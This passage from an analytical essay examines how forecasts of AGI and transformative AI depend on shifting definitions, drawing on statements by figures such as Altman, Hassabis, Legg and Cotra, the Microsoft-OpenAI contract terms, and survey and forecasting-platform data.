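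Karpathy's private estimate has probably moved at least a little. His ten-year estimate was for agents that work like employees, and in one profession they had begun to do so. He had also left an agent to tune a small language model overnight and found that it caught things he had missed after two decades in the field. Wiblin adds that, as far as he could tell, agents improved that December because of more data and computing power, without progress on continual learning or the other supposed bottlenecks. This is a reason for concern about forecasts based on lists of bottlenecks. However, Karpathy gave no new estimate in these remarks, so they are not enough to report that he shortened his AGI timeline.

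In March, Karpathy said that people inside the leading labs feel pressure about what they can say, and that people outside them gradually lose touch with what is coming. In May he joined the Anthropic team that does the initial large-scale training of its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Given the pressure he described, his later statements will need more careful reading.

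### Dates that moved to the present

The same coding agents led other people to announce that AGI had arrived. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that she did not think the model met OpenAI's definition or Wikipedia's, which requires AI to match or surpass people at "virtually all cognitive tasks". For example, she wrote that Opus 4.5 could not manage a vending machine profitably, as people can.

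A single failure like this casts doubt on "virtually all" but much less on "most", because a system could fail at vending machines and a thousand other things and still outperform people at most paid work. Cotra makes a better argument in a footnote. She writes that AI agents still lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, and she thinks this is why they do worse on long, open-ended projects even though they beat experts at one-off tasks. She does not believe that better prompts or surrounding software would fix this. Most jobs consist largely of such projects, so if she is right, the model fell short of "most" too. Ball could reply by counting tasks instead of jobs, but he would also have to leave out physical work or accept a figure like Mowshowitz's 75%.

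The vending machine is still a relevant example. In a July 2026 review, Wiblin lists AI's continuing difficulty running a business among the main pieces of evidence on timelines, and cites a real café and shop with AI managers.

Cotra wrote that the term "AGI" "practically begs to be watered down" and that she tries to avoid it. She preferred to forecast a population of AIs able to sustain itself without people. She thought this was more likely than not within ten years, and expected that many people who say we already have AGI would find that forecast "absolutely crazy". Someone can therefore believe that AGI is already here and still expect much slower change than someone who denies it.

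Investors and consultants have also announced AGI. Sequoia Capital's *2026* offers being able to hire an agent as one test. This is a low bar, because the same article projects that agents should reliably complete tasks that take a human expert a full day only by 2028, and a full year by 2034, while employers would normally expect anyone they hire to manage a day's work. Progress in software has been faster than the article projects. Wiblin found that by July 2026 the best models often, though not necessarily reliably, completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours.

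The consultancy Forrester also uses an undemanding definition of AGI, but it set that definition in advance. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* declares that OpenAI's Astra meets the definition of "competent AGI" that Forrester had published 13 months earlier, which requires AI to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. OpenAI's charter asks for much more, namely systems that are "highly autonomous". Keeping a definition fixed makes a forecaster's own dates comparable with each other, but not with those of forecasters who use different definitions.

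### Altman stops using the word

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given few dates that can be compared, because he often changes the event he is predicting or leaves it undefined. OpenAI has had two definitions of AGI for years, one in its charter and another in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. The company was using the second, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", by February 2023. That definition doesn't mention work, and a system could meet it while employers had no practical way of using it.

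At Davos in January 2024, Altman said that AGI might come fairly soon but would change the world much less than people think. That is an odd description of a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and it suggests that he already had a less consequential event in mind. In September 2024 he gave a timeline for superintelligence rather than AGI, writing that it was possible in "a few thousand days (!)" but might take longer. If "a few" means two or three, that is between 2030 and the end of 2032.

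In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote in his essay *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond it. That month he also told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In the same interview, he complained that the term "AGI" had become sloppy and offered a rough test, which is whether AI can do what very skilled people in important jobs can do. The interview is probably his most useful statement on the subject because it gives both a date and an event.

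In August 2025, Sam Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". He reasonably pointed out that people define it differently, and that if the definition is AI that does a large share of the world's work, the nature of work keeps changing. As machines take over tasks, people move on to others, so the "economically valuable work" of 2030 will differ from that of 2018, when OpenAI wrote its charter. Karpathy had also noticed that society will "refactor" jobs around whatever can be automated. A forecaster could avoid this problem by fixing the list of jobs at a stated date, as Kokotajlo did when he asked about the remote jobs that existed at the time.

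In December 2025 Altman suggested on the *Big Technology* podcast that AGI had more or less already passed without changing much, and proposed that people define superintelligence instead. Taken at face value, these remarks moved his date for AGI from "by January 2029" to "already" in eleven months. We can't tell how much of that shift was a change of belief. The bar he set in January, very skilled people in important jobs, sounds too high for AI to have passed it almost unnoticed. A lower bar combined with an earlier date is ambiguous, because the change in definition alone could explain the whole shift.

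Altman's expectations of superintelligence look steadier. In September 2025 he told a German newspaper that he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people cannot. That roughly matches the early end of his "few thousand days" forecast, although his wording is again loose.

OpenAI still uses the term AGI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but this time he does not define AGI. He uses "superintelligence" when discussing who might hold power and "truly general AI" when discussing who should have access. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) argues that the company has shifted away from the AGI of the 2018 charter and towards present questions of power. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) identifies AI that does AI research as the development to watch, and the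 company expects it to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years".

### Huang answers the question put to him

The AGI estimate of Nvidia's Jensen Huang seems to have dropped from five years to zero in about two years. In March 2024 he said that AI would reach AGI within five years if AGI meant doing very well on a specified set of tests, such as the bar exam and medical exams. He said explicitly that the answer depended on the definition, and that he could not give one for a vaguer definition because engineers need a defined goal.

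Two years later, in March 2026, Lex Fridman supplied the definition when he interviewed Huang on his podcast. He described an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and asked how far off it was. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI." He then explained that the company would not have to last. An AI might make a simple app that billions of people used briefly before the company went out of business. He said there was no chance that 100,000 such agents would build another Nvidia.

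Passing exams and founding a company are different achievements, and it isn't obvious which is harder under Huang's interpretation of founding a company. AI had long been passing professional exams by 2026, so his forecast about tests came true early. There is very little evidence that his beliefs changed, since he was asked two different questions two years apart and answered each rather literally. He gave no definition with his September 2026 announcement, which followed the release of GPT-6 Astra, so it can't be compared with his earlier answers.

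### The definition in the Microsoft contract

For several years OpenAI's definition also mattered financially. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built a system that met the charter's definition. The board could therefore have ended some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that a system met this ambiguous definition.

The two companies looked for a contractual definition that was easier to verify. Gary Marcus, in an essay on AGI discussed below, cites a report in *The Information* that they were considering one based on $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check that figure, but Marcus calls the definition absurd, since by that standard the iPhone achieved AGI long ago. The definition would also exclude a system that could do every job on earth if OpenAI gave it away, or if competitors with equally good systems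 drove the price down to cost.

In October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on AGI and would run until 2032. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not include a test for the panel to apply, so the experts, rather than OpenAI's board, would have to decide what counted as AGI.

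They revised the agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a cap, whatever progress its technology makes. Calendar dates now do the job that AGI used to do in the contract. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake and every reason to find a workable definition of AGI ended up arranging matters so that they didn't need one. (Whether a declaration by a company or a panel should settle anyone else's forecast is a separate question, for the rules of scoring.)

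### Marcus and the moved goalposts

The best-known complaint about these changing definitions comes from Marcus, who wrote around the start of 2025 that "some people shift their goalposts" while others avoid having any. Among his examples were people who had turned AGI into a test of economic output, and then of profit. He also cited Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who declared in October 2023 that language models had already achieved it. Others, including Altman in his latest blog post at the time, discussed AGI at length without defining it.

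The last charge fits Altman's later record well, but the dates undermine the charge about economic definitions. OpenAI's charter, which contains the economic definition, is from 2018. Marcus puts it first on his list of changes to what he presents as the sound original, OpenAI's February 2023 wording, "generally smarter than humans", and says that there has been "a lot of mission creep ever since". If OpenAI changed its definition in 2023, it moved from the economic definition to the one Marcus prefers. And if Karpathy's memory is right, people at OpenAI were using an economic definition from the beginning.

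His stronger objection, to the economic test itself, is that a society could automate every job with a separate specialised system for each, none of them general. The charter's plural phrase "highly autonomous systems" does not rule this out. AI could therefore meet the economic definition without being general, and a forecaster who expects many narrow systems should give that definition an earlier date than one based on generality.

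Marcus also claims that his own goalposts have not moved. He is right about the wording, which few other people in this debate have kept the same. The later essay repeats his May 2023 definition exactly, including the requirement of "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and he says that he will be satisfied when AI meets it "and not until".

The sentence contains no measurement. "Comparable to" human reliability could mean as reliable as a tired temporary worker or as reliable as an airline pilot, and someone could move from one meaning to the other over several years without changing the wording. Marcus did propose more concrete tests, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, as part of a bet he offered Elon Musk. AI should be able to watch a film and explain the characters' motives and the plot twists, do the same for a novel, and work as a competent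 cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. At the "upper bound", it should convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify.

Progress since then has not followed his order of difficulty. By March 2026, Karpathy was mentioning AI models built specially for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and AI now converts proofs of this kind, but robots still can't pass the cooking test. That test also means that Marcus, like Karpathy, never made the concession about physical work, although his general definition doesn't mention it. If AI passes every test except the cooking, either calling it AGI or refusing to would fit the definition he wrote in 2023.

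## Human-level generality

Definitions based on human-level generality compare a machine with a person rather than with a workforce, whether or not anyone would pay for the results. Gary Marcus's tests, which involve films, novels and an unfamiliar kitchen, are one example.

Anyone who uses such a definition has to choose a human for the comparison, such as a typical adult, an expert, or the best person at each task, who will differ from task to task. They also have to decide how many tasks the AI must match the human on, because "most tasks", unlike "all tasks", allows for a serious weakness. TED-AI, for instance, uses top experts and virtually all tasks. They then need a way to test the AI. Some people use an imitation game, in which the AI tries to pass for human in conversation, some use a fixed set of tasks, and some trust their own judgement.

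### Levels and scores

In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed its Levels of AGI, which grade a system separately on how well it performs and how general it is. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes six levels of performance, from no AI at Level 0 to superhuman AI at Level 5, which outperforms everyone. Most of the levels in between compare the system with skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches their median, an "expert" system the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. The Go program AlphaGo performed at the virtuoso level but was narrow. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" that uses this scale is ambiguous unless it specifies a level, because the levels could easily be reached years apart.

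*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind paper, divides human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, then calculating what share of the sample the AI beats on each faculty. One of the paper's example systems scores above the human median on all ten.

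Few ordinary people would score above the median on all ten measures. If the scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, only one in eleven would meet the bar (assuming bell-shaped distributions). An AI could therefore miss it and still have a better all-round profile than most of the people in the sample.

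*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, similarly divides its standard, a "well-educated adult", into separate abilities. The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 is AGI. The tasks resemble those that psychologists give to people, such as recalling the gist of a story. The score leaves out physical skills, although Marcus, a co-author, includes cooking in his own tests. It also leaves out specialised job knowledge and is not meant to predict automation.

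The score rose from 27 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 57 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and at that rate it would reach 100 early in 2029. This projection is a weak forecast because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so those abilities can't add more points, and both models scored zero for long-term memory storage.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way of combining the ten scores, on the grounds that an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs a person as a whole. It recalculates the total with a range of averages, some of which penalise low scores more heavily. An ordinary geometric mean, for example, would give GPT-5 zero, because one of its ten scores is zero. The choice of average affects how close GPT-5 looks to AGI but not what counts as AGI, since a system needs full marks in all ten abilities to reach 100 by any of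 these averages.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition by Hendrycks and his co-authors for specifying its reference human precisely, but points out that they do not state whether performance on request is enough. This omission affects which systems count as AGI. A system that solved every task when a researcher prompted it, and otherwise did nothing, might score 100, but it would not be "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's charter requires.

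### Seventy years between tasks and occupations

The research group AI Impacts has unintentionally measured how much wording alone can affect survey answers. It asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), it emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

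AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to questions about one of two events. The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", was answered by 1,714 people. Another 774 answered about the full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with jury service.

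AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives these years for all three waves:

| Wave | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

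The HLMI date moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 waves, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. This was widely reported as a dramatic change of mind, but the gap between the tasks and occupations wordings in the 2023 wave was more than five times as large. Comparing the 2022 tasks figure with the 2023 occupations figure would suggest that AI researchers had pushed AGI back by 56 years, when both dates had moved closer.

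Readers usually see only the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, of which six gave only the tasks date and one gave both the tasks and occupations dates.

### Different events or unsettled opinions?

Unlike the gap between Marsh's remote jobs and all jobs, the 69-year gap does not follow from the difference in definitions. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. A coherent forecaster should therefore expect full automation of labour no later than HLMI, not 69 years after it. No single respondent contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions, but random assignment should have given the two groups much the same beliefs on average.

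Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but offer several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This difference can't explain much of the gap by itself. The average forecast gave a better than 50% chance of HLMI by 2051, but only a 20% chance that all occupations would be automated by then. For the missing condition to explain that, researchers would have to believe there was at least a 60% chance that a disaster would seriously disrupt science within 28 years.

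People who got the occupations question had just estimated when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. They most often named computing and mathematical jobs, which are similar to their own. Picturing the hardest parts of a particular job may make its automation seem further off than thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Respondents may also have assumed that occupations included physical work but tasks did not, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. If so, they were dating two different events, but not the two that the questions described.

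In a second experiment within the survey, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. It gave the other half fixed horizons, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked for the chance of the event by each one. Both groups were given the same definition of HLMI, but those who named years put a 50% chance of it at 17 years, and those who named probabilities put it at 34.

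Adamczewski's raw figures show the same pattern before any curve-fitting. Respondents asked to name a year gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%. AI Impacts also asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they joined it. Extrapolating from their answers gives about 19 years, which is close to the direct forecast for tasks and far below the 93 years for occupations.

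Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question drew their attention to. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that the experts disagree. He still prefers to pool the answers about tasks with those about occupations, which, combined with his other choices, puts the 50% point at 2073. Pooling stops people from picking whichever date suits them, but it produces a date for an event that nobody was asked about. When measuring definitional drift, the gap between two groups' answers can be much larger than the gap any one person would defend after seeing both questions.

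### Newer surveys and an older HLMI

These results are now dated. In July 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, said that results from a 2024 wave "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). The journal paper published that October still ended with the 2023 wave. In April 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still cited 2047 as researchers' date for HLMI.

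The term HLMI is older than these surveys and used to have a less demanding definition. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of 2040 to 2050 from a poll in 2012 and 2013. It defined HLMI as able to carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human", a wording repeated in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). AI Impacts instead required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its 2016 survey produced a later estimate of 2061. The stricter definition may partly explain the difference, but the respondents also differed. Müller and Bostrom drew 72 of their 170 respondents from a conference on AGI, whose participants might well expect it sooner.

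In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The question defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the article instead defines AGI as outperforming the *top* human on the vast majority of such tasks.

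The 2050 date also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast, they imply a 40% chance that this happens by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, which puts the unconditional median at about 2057. The 2050 date and the earlier survey's 2047 refer to different events, come from different people and are different kinds of number, so their closeness doesn't show that experts barely changed their minds in the three years between the surveys.

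### Tests on paper and "in spirit"

Forecasters on Metaculus have been predicting when two versions of AGI will arrive since 2020, each with written resolution criteria. The weaker version requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy text-only Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, beat about three-quarters of students on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours.

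The stronger version requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges do their best to expose the machine. The system must also answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car. Because the last requirement is physical, a system could match people at every mental task and still fail. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market on Manifold, another forecasting site, uses the same criteria.

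The median for the stronger question was 2055 in January 2022, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). It fell to April 2030 by about February 2025, rose to 2033 that June, and returned to April 2030 in about November 2026. Because the question's criteria are written down, a changed definition is a poor explanation for the 25-year fall. However, the median does not track the beliefs of a fixed group, since the number of forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) grew from about 1,500 to 1,900 between the two April 2030 readings.

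The median forecast on Metaculus' weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), moved almost a year later even as AI improved enormously. In about December 2024, the median was October 2026. By about July 2026, it was September 2027, roughly three years before the stronger version's median at the time. A likely reason is that the question requires a system to be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Someone has to run these rather dated tests on one system and publish the results, and AI companies have little reason to do so.

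Exact criteria may also describe the wrong thing. In a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders estimated a 76% chance that the market's creator would not call the system that resolves the stronger Metaculus question AGI.

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record on shorter-term questions, tried to avoid this problem. In January 2023, the group defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a "top-5%" human with access to experts, where "top-5%" means better at answering knowledge questions than 95% of people (Samotsvety, 2023). At least half the judges would have to rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the human participants. Because some giveaway might let judges keep identifying an AI long after it had become immensely capable and valuable, Samotsvety told its forecasters to read the definition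 "in spirit" and not "as is".

This probably brought their answers closer to what they cared about, but made them harder to compare. The eight forecasters' medians ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. Some of that range must come from disagreement about AI, but each forecaster also had to interpret the spirit of the definition, and Samotsvety did not ask them to write down their interpretations. A forecaster could read the same definition more strictly the next time and give a later date.

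### Shane Legg's 2028

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001, without knowing that Mark Gubrud had already used it. He has kept 2028 as his forecast year for longer than almost anyone has kept to a single year. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast for "human level AGI" unchanged, with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. In October 2023 the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* advertised a discussion of "why he expects AGI around 2028". In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

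Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg distinguishes it from full AGI, which could do everything human minds can do, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, between about 2031 and 2034. The Decoder reported these figures, and DeepMind's description of the interview, reproduced on Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, confirms that he gave separate timelines for the two.

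Legg doesn't seem to have lowered the bar for his prediction since 2023, although he now calls the event "minimal AGI". In the 2023 interview he described AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, which is very close to his later description of minimal AGI. For 2011 we have only the phrase "human level", which fits a typical person better than an Einstein but doesn't rule out the stricter meaning. If he meant full AGI then, he has kept the same year only by predicting a less demanding event, and his estimate for full AGI has moved three to six years later.

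Legg's 2011 forecast was a skewed (log-normal) distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, which puts its median at about 2027. His forecast 14 years later, a 50% chance by 2028, gives the median directly. If both forecasts refer to the same event, his median is now roughly a year later, a remarkably small revision over that time.

### Hassabis and the word "all"

Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, uses a stricter definition, which requires AI to match the best humans at everything. In an interview reported in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he described AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, adding, "And I mean all." Such a system must come up with groundbreaking conjectures, not just solve them, as a new Einstein would, or equal Picasso or Mozart in the arts. In January 2025, in remarks quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis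 on what's still needed*, he complained that AI systems were very strong at some things but "surprisingly weak and flawed" at others.

He has given only approximate dates. In May 2023 he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that AGI could be a few years away, maybe within a decade, which covers roughly 2026 to 2033. In March 2025 he said five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. Blizine (2026) reported that in May 2026 he expected AGI "around 2030". The AI Corner quotes a 2026 talk in which he again said "around 2030" and put the odds at 50%.

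His definition did not visibly change between 2025 and 2026, so his move from "five to ten years" to "around 2030" looks like a change of belief, towards the early end of his range. The size of the change is hard to judge because a range can't be compared directly with a 50% estimate. His 2023 remark is too vague to show a change in either direction, since the period it covered already included 2030.

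The strict definition does seem to account for Hassabis's later date when we compare him with Legg. Hassabis says 2030 and Legg says 2028, but Hassabis's AGI is much closer to Legg's full AGI, which Legg expects between 2031 and 2034. For roughly the same event, then, Hassabis is the more optimistic of the two by one to four years. (Legg may not have meant his "three to six years" as a median, so the exact difference is uncertain.)

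Hassabis's definition explains less of the gap between him and people who expect AGI within a year or two. According to The AI Corner, he thinks that larger models alone may never be enough, and that AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He has also said that AI still lacks long-term memory, which *A Definition of AGI* requires even though its standard is only a well-educated adult. Someone who thinks scaling up current methods is enough could accept Hassabis's definition in full and still expect AGI sooner.

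## Transformative impact and the automation of AI research

Karnofsky defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, expressed this as a growth rate. She said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that AI would count as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times faster, doubling output every 2.5 years instead of every 25.

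The factor of ten comes from the historical rise in world output growth, which Cotra's 2020 report puts at about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% after 1850. The same tenfold increase from today's 2–3% would mean growth of 20–30% a year. At 30%, the economy doubles in about 2.6 years, close to the figure she gave Filan. At 20%, it doubles in 3.8 years, which fits the report's looser wording of "within four years". Cotra called this "a very extreme standard", because most economists think even 6% growth is implausible this century.

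### Dating an effect

Predicting when AI will have a particular effect requires predicting both when it will gain some ability and how people will use it. Cotra's written definition removes some of this difficulty by assuming that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. But the assumption also makes the event harder to observe. If businesses took ten years to adopt the software, TAI could exist in 2040 but barely affect growth statistics until 2050, and people could disagree throughout that decade about whether it had arrived.

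Cotra told Filan that she and her colleagues accepted this lack of concreteness to avoid other arguments, such as whether the AI would be a single program and whether it would have feelings.

People also disagree about how large the effect will be. Rob Wiblin said in his 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Cotra that thoughtful people's estimates of AGI's peak effect on the economy ranged from an extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth to growth of 1,000% a year or more. Someone at the low end could expect AGI in 2030 and still think TAI will never arrive.

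Cotra described a panel in New York whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten speakers expected it by 2030, yet a few questions later eight said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When Cotra asked about the tension, they quickly retreated to a milder idea of AGI, which they said we more or less had already. Cotra expected AGI later than most of the panel, but she thinks there's a good chance that the world of 2050 will be as different from ours as ours is from that of hunter-gatherers.

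She traces the disagreement to two readings of economic history. People who expect a small effect point to about 150 years of roughly 2% growth in the leading economies, during which electricity, television and computers arrived without visibly raising the growth rate. People who expect a large effect point to the past 10,000 years, over which growth sped up many times. They argue that larger populations had more ideas, which led to better food production and still larger populations, and that AI and robots that could build more AI and robots would restart that loop. This evidence doesn't bear on when AI will gain a given ability, so two forecasters can agree on when AGI will arrive and still differ by decades on TAI.

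### From 2050 to 2040

For her 2020 report, Cotra needed to forecast something more concrete than a growth rate. She imagined a single trained model that would transform the economy if people ran copies of it everywhere, and asked when someone could afford the computing power to train it. According to a guide by the research group Epoch AI, treating computing power as the main bottleneck gave her something she could measure.

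She started with a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well and as cheaply as the worker. She put the brain's computing power at about 10^15 operations per second, allowed for a model ten times larger because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's, and estimated how much computation its training would take. Her estimates spanned 22 orders of magnitude, and her median date was about 2050. She told Filan that TAI might come sooner if several specialised models could do the job together, or later if developers lacked the right training data.

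In August 2022 Cotra moved her median TAI estimate to about 2040 and raised her chance of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Stein-Perlman (2022) announced the change on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader suggested adding the word "median" and her 15% chance by 2030 to the headline. These additions would have clarified the estimate, but they would not have shown that Cotra's picture of TAI had also changed.

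Ajeya Cotra listed her reasons for a shorter timeline roughly in order of importance, starting with a "somewhat lower bar" for transformative AI (TAI). In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost all the tasks of remote workers, especially scientific research. This resembles PASTA, the Cold Takes term for AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering would probably be enough, provided that this made AI progress many times faster.

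If AI researchers are ten years of work away from building an AI scientist, and AIs that can do AI research suddenly speed up the field tenfold, the remaining work would take one year. The AI scientist would then arrive about a year after the AI researcher and bring about the rest of the transformation. Automating AI research should also be easier than automating every field.

Cotra hadn't changed her formal definition of TAI, only her view of which ability would be enough to meet it. But for a reader who, based on the virtual human, took "2050" as a date for AI that can do nearly any remote job, her estimate would now be for an easier event.

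There is no clean way to work out how many of the ten years came from the lower bar, because lowering it affected much of the rest of Cotra's calculation. A model that only has to do AI research can be smaller and can learn from shorter tasks. Her calculation included a training horizon, roughly how long the model has to work on each example before it can learn from the result. A longer horizon makes training more expensive. Her median horizon in 2020 was several hours, partly because she thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills efficiently, as people do.

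By 2022 she had seen little evidence that this kind of learning would take less compute to train than she had thought, but she had decided that the first transformative models could probably do without it. This was the second reason on her list. The third was that she gave more weight to a horizon of about one second, like GPT-3's, a change she said had seemed more important once she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. Her top three reasons therefore overlap heavily.

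The number of years saved also depends on how quickly training gets cheaper. If the lower bar reduces the computation needed by a factor of 32, or five halvings, it saves ten years when the cost of training halves every two years, but only five when the cost halves every year. Cotra was revising this rate at the same time, because she now expected profitable AI to attract more investment and early AI to speed up research.

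She had also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computing power in 2020 as she had assumed. At her rate of one doubling every 2.5 years, that difference equaled about eight years of hardware progress. It shortened her timeline by less than that, because spending was also growing and algorithms were improving. The correction had nothing to do with the definition, and she put it last among her reasons for a shorter timeline. If we estimated the effect of each reason separately, the sum could easily exceed ten years.

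### If computing power is the limit

Cotra's argument assumes that a shortage of human labour holds AI research back. Critics of the 2022 update replied that computing power is a major bottleneck, even for many small experiments. Even if AIs replaced every researcher immediately, they would have to share the existing chips. Cotra had cited surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks, but the records on two of them, in mathematics and general knowledge, had come mostly from combining fairly simple techniques with huge amounts of computation.

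How much AI can speed up research depends on how much of the work it can't accelerate. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, doing everything else instantly would only double the pace. For a tenfold speed-up, waiting could take up no more than a tenth of their time.

The answer also affects how we should read Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040. As an illustration, suppose she had always put AI that can do AI research ten years before AI that can do almost all remote work, and ignore her other reasons for revising. Her 2040 is then a date for the AI researcher, and her new date for the remote worker depends on the speed-up:

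| Speed-up of AI research | New date for the remote worker | Change of belief about the remote worker | Definitional drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2041 | −9 years | −1 year |
| Twofold | 2045 | −5 years | −5 years |
| None | 2050 | 0 | −10 years |

If Cotra is right about the speed-up, the two events are only a year apart, so it hardly matters which one she dates. The more computing power limits research, the more of her revision comes from the change in definition, and the less useful the 2040 date is for predicting the original event.

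Her new bar required AI progress to become many times faster. If the critics are right, automating most research tasks would not be enough to meet it. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes an ability that might be. He thinks AIs would speed up research massively if they got more out of expensive experiments than top human experts do. This would take research taste as good as the experts', which he considers at least several years away at the current rate of progress. But such taste may not be strictly necessary, because as he understands it, a lot of progress comes from fairly routine work, which means very fast engineers with mediocre taste could still speed it up a great deal.

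Google DeepMind tracks the automation and the acceleration of AI research as separate thresholds. According to FutureSearch (2026), the company listed both as "not reached" for its Gemini 4 Argon model as of October 2026.

### The argument over 2050

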